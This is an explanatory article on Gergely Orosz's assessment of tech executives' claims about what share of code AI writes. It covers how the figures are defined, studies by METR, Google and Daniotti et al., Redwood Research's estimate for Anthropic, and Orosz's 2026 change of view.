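# Gergely Orosz on executives' claims about how much code AI writes

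## Who Gergely Orosz is and what a share of AI-written code counts

Gergely Orosz is a former software engineer and engineering manager who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about how technology companies build software. Since October 2024, the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic have each said publicly what share of their company's code AI writes, or how large they expect that share to become. Orosz has examined the exact wording of such statements and the interests of the people making them, and compared the statements with what engineers tell him. By 2026 he was also drawing on his own work with AI coding tools, and his view had changed.

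Orosz writes on The Pragmatic Engineer's website that he built trading software at J.P. Morgan, worked on Skype for Xbox One and Skype for Web at Skype and Microsoft, joined the travel search company Skyscanner, and then headed mobile, web and backend teams at Uber in Amsterdam for four years. AI Engineer's conference profile, *The Pragmatic Engineer*, dates his blog to 2015 and his paid newsletter to 2021. Orosz says the newsletter has more than one million readers.

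Most of his income comes from subscribers, and the rest comes from books, podcast sponsors and YouTube advertising, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Ethics Statement*. He takes no payment for writing about a company and owns no shares in any listed company, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. He holds small stakes in private companies, typically $5,000 to $15,000 each, and advises two companies in return for equity. His declared interests include DX, which sells measurements of how well engineering teams work and which he both invests in and advises. He has also invested in incident.io, a start-up whose engineers he quotes on their use of AI. A firm like DX benefits when managers distrust a single headline percentage and want fuller measurements, so his use of its data deserves scrutiny.

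His reporting rests mainly on conversations. For a talk in London in June 2025, *Software engineering with GenAI in 2025* (Orosz, 2025), he asked engineers at AI tool makers, large technology companies and AI start-ups, along with several independent engineers, how they were using AI tools. The article that followed, *Software engineering with LLMs in 2025* (Orosz, 2025), drew on five engineers at Google and six at Amazon, most of them unnamed. One start-up, which designs proteins with AI, asked him to withhold its name because it had not kept using any AI coding tool and felt pressure not to appear "anti-AI". Conversations can reveal things like this that a company would not announce, but they cannot establish or refute a percentage of code written by AI. Five engineers are too few to represent Google, where *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues,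 2026) drew on the records of some 54,000 developers for a single analysis.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

The share of code written by AI is some amount of AI-produced code divided by some total. An executive who says "30% of our code is written by AI" hasn't defined either quantity.

The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted in the total. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google", a figure that covers only new code. A large company keeps many years of older code in service, so AI could write every line added this month while barely changing its share of the whole. The total may also cover only part of the company. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, spoke in April 2025 of 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75%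 of its new code*. That is easy to misremember as a figure for all of Microsoft.

The numerator, the amount of AI-written code, depends on when someone counts it. An engineer accepts some of an AI tool's suggestions, may rewrite some of them, and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change to the team's shared code. In code review, another engineer checks the change and may ask for parts to be removed before it is merged. A count of accepted suggestions will therefore usually be higher than a count of the AI code that is merged.

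The share also depends on which tools are counted. Code completion suggests the next few characters or lines while an engineer types. A coding agent receives a task, edits files, runs tests and revises its own work. Windsurf, a company that makes an AI code editor, told Orosz that its agent and completion tool together wrote about 95% of its code. Its competitor Cursor estimated 40% to 50% for its own product. Those two numbers don't show whether Windsurf's engineers gave more of their work to an agent than Cursor's did or just accepted more completions.

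Pichai's wording varied. In Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), he recalled his earlier figure as 25% of checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and said it was now "well over 30%". That wording could count a whole change in which AI supplied only one line. Google wrote on a company web page that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code. *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025), the trade magazine CRN's report on the call, presented the number as a share of employees instead of code.

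An invented example shows how much the AI share can vary with what is counted. An engineer types 600 characters and accepts 200 more from code completion. An agent writes another 1,200. During review, a colleague has 400 of the agent's characters deleted. The remaining code goes into a codebase that then holds one million characters, and AI wrote none of the older code.

| What the company counts | Calculation | AI-written share |
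|---|---|---|
| Completion against typing, agent left out | 200 / 800 | 25% |
| Completion and agent, before review | 1,400 / 2,000 | 70% |
| Completion and agent, after review | 1,000 / 1,600 | 62.5% |
| Changes that AI touched, if it touched every one | all changes | 100% |
| The whole codebase | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

All five rows describe the same work, and they show why figures from different years can be hard to compare. If a company reports 25% one year and 70% the next, its engineers may have started using agents, or they may have been using them all along and the company has only now begun to count the code agents write.

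Most of this is general background that did not originate with Orosz. In the week Pichai gave his first figure, Orosz wrote in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* that most attention had gone to the 25%, but that he was more interested in the second half of the sentence, "reviewed and accepted by engineers". He took the phrase to mean that no AI code went into production at Google without a human check, even though the company has unusually heavy automated testing. He thought Google was right to work this way.

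### Google's published formula

The 25% in the table's first row comes from a formula that Google has made public. In a company research post of June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the share for code completion as

accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

and reported that it had reached 50%. Engineers were accepting 37% of the suggestions that stayed on their screens for more than three quarters of a second. Text that engineers copied and pasted did not enter the total.

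Leaving out pasted text raises AI's share considerably. Tabachnyk and colleagues published the completion figure for four weeks of March 2025 both ways. AI's share was 28.7% when the total included pasted text (except whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more) and 70.6% when it didn't. Together the two figures imply that of every 100 characters in the first total, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Programmers move existing code around a great deal, and it isn't obvious whether a pasted line should count as writing.

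Google has not said in either publication that Pichai's figures use this formula, and Pichai gave no method when he updated his number in April 2025. The 2024 post came out four months before his first figure, and the 2026 paper does not mention his figures. A share of 50% in June 2024 is hard to reconcile with "more than a quarter" in October if both leave out pastes. The version with pastes fits better, since 28.7% in March 2025 is not far from "well over 30%" in April, and other AI tools might account for the difference. But Pichai was talking about checked-in code, and the formula counts characters as they enter the editor, before any review. It is only a reasonable guess that his figures use the formula.

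### Code, work, time and jobs

Even a perfectly defined share of code would not measure how much of the work AI does. Tabachnyk and colleagues call their share a "proxy" for productivity, and they sought better evidence by studying a different tool, which makes small edits from a typed instruction. They compared about 36,000 Google developers who adopted it during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. They estimate that adopters submitted 17.5% more changes a month than they otherwise would have. Active coding time per change, adjusted for the change's size, did not shift measurably. The tool was not randomly assigned, and the researchers concede that engineers may have adopted it just as they entered a busy coding phase, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The number of changes submitted is still a far more direct measure of output than a count of characters.

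Orosz himself distinguished AI's share of code from its effect on productivity. In mid-2025 he reported a DX survey of 38,000 developers in which the median estimate of time saved by AI tools was around four hours a week, a tenth of a 40-hour week. He compared this with Pichai's estimate, from a podcast, that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% more productive. Within a few months, Pichai had put AI's share of code at well over 30% and the productivity gain at about 10%. The two figures don't contradict each other. Orosz explained that engineers also spend much of their time thinking, talking to colleagues, doing administration and reviewing code. The 10% "feels grounded to me", he wrote. The survey supports that figure less than it seems to, though, because it relied on developers' own estimates. In a guest article for the newsletter, *How tech companies measure the impact of AI on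 software development* (Orosz and Tacho, 2025), DX's chief technology officer, Laura Tacho, cited a study by the research group METR in which AI slowed developers down while they believed they were working faster.

The same article contains the newsletter's bluntest criticism of the AI-written share from that period, made by Tacho rather than Orosz. She argued that no single metric is good enough alone, "especially the percentage of committed code that is AI-generated". She said that counting lines of code had fallen out of favour as a measure of productivity long before AI, and came back because it is easy and makes good headlines. In her summary for DX's *How 18 companies measure AI's impact in engineering*, she called the figures incomplete rather than false.

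The effect on jobs is even harder to infer from the share of code that AI writes. A company whose engineers save four hours a week can build more, test more or employ fewer people. Orosz and Tacho also report that some companies planned to hire less to pay for AI tools, which could reduce employment whatever the share.

### Estimates from outside

Executives' figures come from company logs. Google can record every keystroke and accepted suggestion in its own editor, so its data is very precise, but outsiders cannot check it. Researchers without that access have to infer from finished code how much of it AI wrote.

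The most ambitious attempt is Daniotti et al. (2026), published in *Science* that January. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job) from human-written ones. Their human examples were largely Python code from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in plain English and a second model write a new function from the description. Using two models kept the new function from copying the original too closely. On functions outside its training data, the classifier scored 0.96 on a standard scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

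They then ran it on 5 million functions from about 31 million commits (saved sets of changes) by some 160,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimate that by the end of 2024, AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced developers for 27%. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with only 3.6% more commits per quarter, and all of that gain came from senior developers. An earlier draft, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), put the US share at 30.1% and the increase in commits at 2.4%, and those figures still circulate.

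Daniotti et al. note that their 29% is "remarkably similar" to the rates reported for Microsoft and Amazon, and take this as a sign that the result holds beyond open-source Python. That inference seems too strong, because they counted functions, while Nadella was speaking of some projects and did not describe his method. The table above also shows how easily different measures can produce the same number by chance. The study is better evidence that a figure of about a quarter to a third was plausible for late 2024, and it was done independently by people with no AI product to sell. It covers only public projects in one programming language and does not measure code quality. Its classifier is also somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI.

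Its main limitation is that the data stop in December 2024, before the coding agents that Orosz found experienced engineers praising in mid-2025. They therefore cannot test later claims, such as Pichai's April 2026 figure of 75% of new code, reported in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) instead searched GitHub for commits attributed to AI tools. It analysed 302,600 of them in 6,299 public projects and found that the monthly number climbed steeply from the middle of 2025. This helps date the change but does not show what share of code AI writes, because the study selected projects that already contained such commits, and a developer who accepts a completion and commits it under their own name may leave no trace of the AI tool.

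## October 2024 to summer 2025: Google's quarter, Zuckerberg's forecast and what engineers said

On Alphabet's earnings call of 29 October 2024, Sundar Pichai (2024) gave his first figure for the share of Google's new code written by AI, more than a quarter. The figure took up two sentences of his long prepared remarks. He added that this use of AI helped engineers "do more and move faster", but didn't say how much faster. He was speaking to investors at a time when critics were accusing technology companies of "blowing AI smoke on earnings calls", as McKenna (2024) put it in Fortune. The headline of McKenna's report, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, dropped the word "new", which turned a claim about recent work into a claim about all of Google's code.

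In his earliest comment on the subject, Orosz accepted the 25% figure. The words "reviewed and accepted by engineers" interested him because he knew Google had other safeguards. In The Pragmatic Engineer he listed canarying, or releasing a change to a small fraction of users first, and feature flags, which let a team switch off new code without a new release. Both limit the damage from a bad change, yet Google still had engineers approve AI-written code. He also assumed that Google was ahead of its competitors in building AI into its engineering, and predicted that generating code with AI would become the norm across the largest technology companies. "I suspect it already is," he added.

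### Zuckerberg's "mid-level engineer"

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a much larger claim on Joe Rogan's podcast. As quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would "have an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code. He said it would be "really expensive to run" at first. Over time, he expected "AI engineers instead of people engineers" to build much of the code in Meta's apps, but he gave no date for that.

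Only the first part of the forecast has a deadline, and it contains three hedges ("probably", "effectively", "a sort of"). In that part, Zuckerberg predicts that such an AI will exist, not that Meta will replace its mid-level engineers with it during 2025. ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development?* (2025) reported that Meta "could begin replacing software engineers with AI as early as 2025", which applies the first part's deadline to the second part's prediction.

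The forecast also ties the job of mid-level engineer to one skill, writing code. Mid-level engineers complete well-defined projects with little supervision, and writing the code is only part of that. To add a button that lets users download their data, for example, an engineer has to find out which systems hold the data, ask the lawyers what the file must include, and warn the team whose database will take the extra load. After the release, the same engineer is called when downloads start failing at night. An AI could write all the code for the feature and still leave most of this work to a person.

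Rahul Pandey, a former tech lead at Meta, made a similar objection on Taro, a careers site for engineers that Pandey co-founded. Pandey thought AI could plausibly match or beat mid-level engineers at coding, but that other parts of the job would then matter more. Pandey also argued that executives gain from outlandish claims, which make their companies look innovative and can raise valuations.

Orosz does not appear to have answered the forecast directly. No issue title from January to May 2025 in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Sitemap* (2025) mentions it. *The Pulse #120*, the first issue of his news series after the podcast, led with a hiring freeze for software engineers at Salesforce. He may have commented inside an issue for paying subscribers, which the titles wouldn't show, but there is no basis for attributing Pandey's or anyone else's objections to him.

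Meta's hiring gives weak evidence about how literally to take the forecast, since a company with a capable coding AI can still hire people. Within days of the podcast, Meta announced that it would cut about 5% of its staff for poor performance, and it planned to refill the roles, according to Fortune's *Meta to cut roughly 5% of staff, targeting lowest performers* (2025). That October it was still advertising for entry-level software engineers, according to Burleigh's *Meta is hiring entry-level roles that pay up to $290,000 a year* (2025). (Much larger cuts came in May 2026, when Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers, according to Orosz in *The Pulse*.) What several engineers were telling Orosz by June 2025 fits fairly well with the narrow version of the forecast, an AI that writes code at roughly the level he predicted, but not with the version in the headlines, an AI that does the whole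 job.

### Nadella's "maybe 20%, 30%"

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in April 2025, on stage with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at LlamaCon, Meta's conference for AI developers. ITPro's *‘Developers will need to adapt’* summarised Nadella as revealing that AI had written up to 30% of Microsoft's code, but his own wording was looser. He put the share at "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" (repos are where teams store their code) and added that "some of our projects are probably all written by software".

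Nadella may have meant that software wrote 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repos and in some of its projects, or that it wrote 20% to 30% of the code in the repos and, separately, all of the code in a few projects. Either way, "inside of our repos today" literally describes all the code Microsoft keeps, including decades of work on its older products, and a share that high is hard to believe for all of it. He was more likely thinking of recent code. "Written by software" is vague too, because programmers used simpler programs to generate repetitive code long before language models existed. Nadella added that results varied by programming language, with Python going well and C++ proving harder, which is another reason not to apply one percentage to the whole company.

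Zuckerberg gave no current figure for Meta. He bet that within the next year "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI". He was describing a system Meta was building to help develop its Llama models, so "the development" may have meant only that work. By spring 2025, Google had given a share of new code, Microsoft a rough guess about code in its repositories, and Meta a forecast. Headlines put all three side by side as if they measured the same thing.

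### What engineers told Orosz in mid-2025

Orosz discussed the contrast between executives and engineers in his June 2025 talk at LDX3, a conference for engineering managers, and in the July article that expanded it. He began the article with two extremes, one of which was confident statements from AI companies' executives. He wrote that these came from "companies with AI products to sell", and added, "Of course they pump up its capabilities."

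On the other side, he cited two failures. Devin, a coding agent made by the start-up Cognition, had introduced a bug that sent millions of unneeded events to an analytics service and cost a team $733. Orosz held the developer who had accepted the change responsible, but also argued that a tool with such untrustworthy output was nowhere near taking engineers' jobs. The second failure involved the public preview of an agent for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which was working on .NET, Microsoft's platform for building software. The agent added tests that failed, and Microsoft's engineers had to tell it to start again. They eventually closed several of its pull requests because they had given up on getting usable results. Orosz gave Microsoft credit for letting this happen in public.

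Two embarrassing episodes are weak evidence of how often agents failed, even in early 2025, and no evidence about the agents of late 2026. Orosz called them "amusing examples" and did not rest his conclusion on them. After setting out both extremes, he asked what the truth was and turned to his interviews.

The highest numbers came from companies that build AI coding tools. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said that 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came from Claude Code itself. Orosz's article describes this code as written "by" Claude Code, while the slides for his talk describe it as written "with" Claude Code, which could include code that an engineer reworked heavily. The figure covers only one product, so it can't confirm or refute the broader forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code.

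Windsurf's 95% and Cursor's 40% to 50% also came from the companies' own teams, and Orosz found even Cursor's number "surprisingly high". Nobody outside these firms could check the figures. The firms also had unusual advantages, because their engineers knew the tools better than anyone and worked on young products rather than decades-old code. At Windsurf, people who were not engineers had started building software too. The head of partnerships made a price-quoting system that replaced one the company had been buying from a supplier.

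The five Google engineers Orosz spoke to described AI features in nearly every internal tool, including the code editor, the code review system and code search. One said that Google was "taking a cautious approach" so that engineers could trust the tools from the start. Another said, more cynically, that AI projects were spreading across the company because leadership liked to see them and they helped teams win funding. A former engineer recalled that usage had been disappointingly low around mid-2024, even for simple jobs like writing documentation.

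That recollection is hard to reconcile with Google's report, from the same summer, that completion accounted for half of the characters in its formula. One likely explanation is that engineers can accept a suggestion with a single keystroke, without deciding to use AI. They have to choose to open a chat window and ask for documentation, and may rarely have done so. AI can therefore write a high share of the code even where engineers would say they hardly use it.

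Amazon strongly encouraged its engineers to use its own assistant, Amazon Q Developer. About half of the six people Orosz interviewed there came to like it after an upgrade in April 2025. Most of the six also used Anthropic's Claude models for writing tasks such as planning documents and performance reviews, which a count of code would not include.

Start-ups that make other kinds of AI product disagreed sharply about AI coding tools. At incident.io, whose software helps companies handle outages, the whole team used Claude Code regularly. At the protein-design start-up that asked Orosz not to name it, a few dozen engineers had tried several tools and kept almost none. One told him, "It's still faster to just write correct code than to review LLM code". The company had also tried an AI tool for code review and found 90% of its comments unhelpful. It had got more help from two conventional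 Python tools, the package manager uv and the code checker ruff, than from AI. The engineer wondered whether the company was in "a weird niche", and Orosz thought its software was unusual.

Orosz gave the most weight to independent and veteran engineers. Enthusiasm from AI vendors and heavy investment by large companies did not surprise him, but several of these engineers had doubted AI tools until very recently. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told him that Claude Code had become "shockingly good" and avoided many of the model's mistakes because it could run the code and check the results. Simon Willison, a creator of the web framework Django, said that improvements over the previous six months had turned coding agents from "fun toy demos" into tools for daily use. Peter Steinberger, who founded the document-software company PSPDFKit, had gone back to regular coding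 and thought a capable engineer could now produce 10 to 20 times as much as before.

Most of these people had no coding tool to sell, so their testimony is more useful than a vendor's percentage. But Orosz chose whom to interview. Ronacher and Steinberger had each published an enthusiastic post about AI coding shortly before he spoke to them, and he would have been much less likely to notice an equally experienced engineer who had tried an agent and been unimpressed. Steinberger's multiple is also an unmeasured impression. Still, the interviews establish that by June 2025 some very good engineers with little reason to exaggerate found agents useful every day, and that they dated the change to the previous few months.

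Orosz concluded that a "step-change" was under way and urged engineers to try the tools. He was more guarded on his page about the talk, where he said that AI tools would probably change how engineers build software, that nobody yet knew exactly how, and that people should experiment with an open and critical mind.

### Why 30% of the code can mean a 10% gain

Nearly everyone Orosz quoted used AI more than the typical developer, as he showed himself with the DX survey of 38,000 developers. At the median company, about half of the developers used AI tools at least once a week, and at the top companies around 60% did. He thought no earlier developer tool had reached half the profession so fast. But half of all developers were not using AI even weekly, and he assumed that many of them had tried it and decided against it, or worked for employers who had not invested in it.

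Orosz also compared the survey's median saving of four hours a week with a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI could make engineers ten times as productive. The four-hour figure probably covers only people who use the tools. If half of a company's developers don't, the saving across all of them would be less than 10% of working time.

A hypothetical example shows how Pichai's 30% share of code can fit with his 10% gain in productivity. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code, and AI writes 30% of that code. If those lines would have taken as long to write as the rest, the engineer saves 30% of 16 hours, or 4.8 hours. The engineer then spends 0.8 hours prompting the tool and checking its output, so the net saving is four hours, or 10% of the week.

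The real saving could easily be smaller. AI tools tend to be most reliable on routine code, which the engineer would have typed quickly anyway, so 30% of the lines may account for much less than 30% of the coding time. Even if AI wrote all of this engineer's code instantly and without mistakes, the other 24 hours of work would remain, and output could rise by at most two-thirds. Altman's tenfold gain would require a week's work to fit into four hours, so AI would also have to take over most of the meetings, planning and review.

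Laura Tacho of DX told Orosz that the tools were great for individual developers but "not yet that good at the organizational level". He thought this made sense, since a team that writes code faster also has to review, test and release it faster, and some steps, such as waiting for customers to respond, don't speed up at all. Google seemed to expect the same pressure. A former engineer there said friends who kept its services running were preparing for ten times as many lines of code to reach production.

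### The METR trial

The METR trial that Tacho cited, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025), showed how wrong developers' own estimates of the time they save can be. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Because they defined each task before the flip, AI could not improve the result just by producing more code or splitting the work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

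Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also found that the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected size of the task, when AI was allowed. A company that tracked only the amount of code would have recorded a large improvement even though the work was taking longer.

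Orosz found the result "very surprising" and discussed it that month in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*. He suggested that waiting for AI output forces programmers to switch to something else, which destroys the concentration that good programming needs. The trial offers only mixed support for this. The programmers spent just 4% of their time waiting for the AI, but they were idle somewhat more often when they could use it, and time lost to broken concentration would not be counted as waiting.

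He also quoted Willison's view that the programmers were still learning to use the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before (Orosz's summary reversed that figure), and the one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked 38% faster with AI. Orosz warned against relying on a single case. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, which counts against Willison's explanation, though a benefit could still appear later. Orosz concluded that time saved on coding "doesn't automatically translate into higher productivity".

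Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their setting. The programmers they studied knew their projects extremely well, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI might help much more on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. The slowdown was also measured with the tools of early 2025, and METR's attempt to update the result ran into an unusual problem.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the people and tasks that would have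 benefited most from AI were often missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

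## Winter 2025 to 2026: Orosz accepts that AI can write most code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a forecast that Orosz later admitted he had doubted. Amodei described a world where AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He therefore expected AI to reach 90% by 10 September 2025 at the latest, and considered essentially all of the code only a possibility for March 2026.

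Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to decide what the app is for, make the main design choices, fit the new code to other people's, and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained, but thought AI would "eventually" take those over too.

If Amodei meant all the code in the world, his forecast almost certainly failed. Daniotti et al. estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024, and that share would have had to triple in little more than eight months. In the autumn of 2025 The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the forecast. Its answer began with a grade of F and an estimate that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary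 of industry surveys is poor evidence, but Amodei himself has claimed success only for particular companies.

Amodei's claims about Anthropic were loose. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only his first answer.

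### Redwood Research's estimate

On 22 October 2025, Redwood Research, which works on the risks of advanced AI, disputed the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It read the forecast charitably, as being about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the code that the company's engineers merged for use by colleagues or customers, and around 90% on a minority of teams. For all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, it thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

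Both estimates can be true of the same engineers. Suppose they merge 1,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and also have AI write 4,000 lines of one-off scripts. AI has then written 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code, and the engineers have typed 500 lines by either measure. Redwood thought most people would take Amodei to mean merged code, so it called his prediction "probably false in a straightforward sense".

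Redwood's figure came partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it any better than Amodei's. But it fits what Anthropic published later. *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026, so 50% in October 2025 is plausible. A footnote explains that the leadership's estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, which is the distinction Redwood had drawn.

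Redwood had expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. The figure of more than 80% dates from the fourteenth month. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records omit some of Claude's code and humans didn't type all of the remaining code either. But the company has published nothing showing that AI was writing 90% of its merged code by September 2025.

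Redwood also guessed that if AI really wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. One reader objected that engineers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* summarises a survey that Anthropic later ran among its staff, who reported a productivity gain of about 50% and said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. This gain is closer to Redwood's guess, but it is self-reported, and AI's share of merged code was probably still below 90%.

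Boris Cherny, who created and runs Claude Code, was more careful than Amodei that October. In the NPR report *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (Michigan Public, 2025), he said that Claude Code wrote "most code" at Anthropic but declined to give a percentage, explaining, "We're still working on the science." He also said that an engineer should review every line.

### What changed Orosz's mind

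Orosz (2026) wrote on 6 January, in *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, that he and many others had been sceptical of Amodei's forecast. He thought the turning point had come with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, which were released in November and December 2025.

Orosz had spent the winter break building features he had put off for months, including group subscriptions for companies and an admin panel for his newsletter. He described what he wanted, reviewed the model's code, checked that the tests passed and prompted again, and eventually put a few hundred lines into production. While travelling, he did the same from his phone. Claude opened the pull requests, GitHub ran the tests, and he reviewed and merged the changes. He admitted that this was low-risk work and that automated tests covered all the business logic. It was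 a small trial under favourable conditions, but he had the experience to judge whether the code was good.

Other engineers reported the same thing. Orosz quoted people at Google, at the web-hosting company Vercel and at Amp, which makes a coding agent, and pointed out that their employers sell AI tools for developers. He added two engineers with no such tie. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, said the improved models had reversed his position on AI. Adam Wathan, who created Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, had reached a similar view. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who left years ago, had called AI coding tools overhyped in October and had thoroughly revised that opinion by 26 December.

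Reversals like Karpathy's are better evidence than praise from long-standing enthusiasts, because one person applied much the same standards twice, two months apart. But they don't show how many engineers tried the new models and saw little difference. The change also came earlier for some engineers. Willison (2025) wrote in September that the idea of AI writing 90% of code had mostly come from people selling AI tools, but that more credible people were now reporting it too. His example was Armin Ronacher, who said AI had written more than 90% of one component at his new company, two months before Opus 4.5 was released.

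Orosz had mixed feelings about the change. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, a section of the January article, he says that AI will very probably write most of the code he puts into production from now on. He felt as if "something valuable is being taken away", because it had taken him years of effort to become good at coding.

### Cherny's 100%

On 27 December 2025 Cherny gave the kind of number he had withheld in October, but only for his own work. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Cherny said he had merged 259 pull requests in thirty days, or between eight and nine a day, and that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written every line. The pull requests added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so much of the work evidently replaced or deleted existing code.

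Orosz accepted the report, though he objected that outsiders can't easily verify it because Claude Code is closed source, and that Cherny, as its creator, naturally wants to show off what it can do. He had talked with Cherny, including for an earlier article on how Anthropic built Claude Code, and trusted him. The report also matched his own experience. He now let Claude Code generate everything he committed, and when he disliked the result he prompted again instead of fixing it by hand. Even in code he knew well, this was about as fast as making the edit himself, if not faster.

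Orosz trusts Cherny to report honestly, and his own experience suggests that what Cherny described is possible. Together these make it credible that a skilled engineer could stop typing code by the end of 2025, but they aren't evidence about the average engineer. Orosz overreached when he wrote that Amodei's forecast "came to pass in December", because one man's work on one product can't fulfil a forecast about "the code", and the deadline had passed more than three months earlier.

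Cherny wasn't typical even at Anthropic. In late January, Nolan (2026) quoted him in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan the figure was 70% to 90% across the company and about 90% for Claude Code.

By June 2026 Cherny was saying that Claude Code had written 100% of its own code. According to *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he also said that a team of Claude instances now reviewed pull requests and that a human still approved them. Human approval is a much smaller role than the line-by-line review he had called for eight months earlier, and it gives less assurance than the review by engineers that Orosz had noticed in Pichai's first statement.

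Redwood and Orosz reached different conclusions largely because they asked different questions. Redwood asked how much of one company's merged code AI had written by October 2025. Orosz asked whether AI could write nearly all the code of an engineer who let it, and he used models released after Redwood's post. If half of a company's engineers have AI write all their code, the other half write all their own, and both halves merge equal amounts, Orosz's claim holds for the first half, but AI has written only 50% of the company's merged code.

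### How far Orosz expected it to spread

Orosz's forecast was narrower than Amodei's. He assumed that during 2026 AI tools would become good enough to generate about 90% or more of the code "for many devs and teams". He thought this was most likely at start-ups still searching for a product that customers want, where throwing code away does little harm, and in new projects, which have no existing codebase to understand. For his own work the 90% figure felt "true enough", but he named the technologies he used, such as TypeScript and React, which are popular and well represented in the models' training data.

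He expected plenty of exceptions, including codebases where the tools wouldn't work well enough and developers who would choose not to rely on them. Peter Steinberger had stopped reading the code that AI generated for his new software, but Orosz thought reading AI-generated code would stay important in mature software and wherever security mattered.

Orosz later summarised his prediction less carefully. In *The Future of Software Engineering with AI*, published on 24 February, Orosz (2026) wrote that he had predicted AI would write "almost all code, going forward", leaving out his earlier qualification about many developers and teams. He immediately gave a counterexample. At a conference he had hosted in San Francisco, he met an engineer who wrote low-level code for embedded devices and still typed most of it. AI generated between a third and a half of this engineer's code, and the share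 was rising. The engineer was the only person Orosz met there who hadn't switched to agents, but people who attend a conference run by The Pragmatic Engineer probably follow new tools more closely than most.

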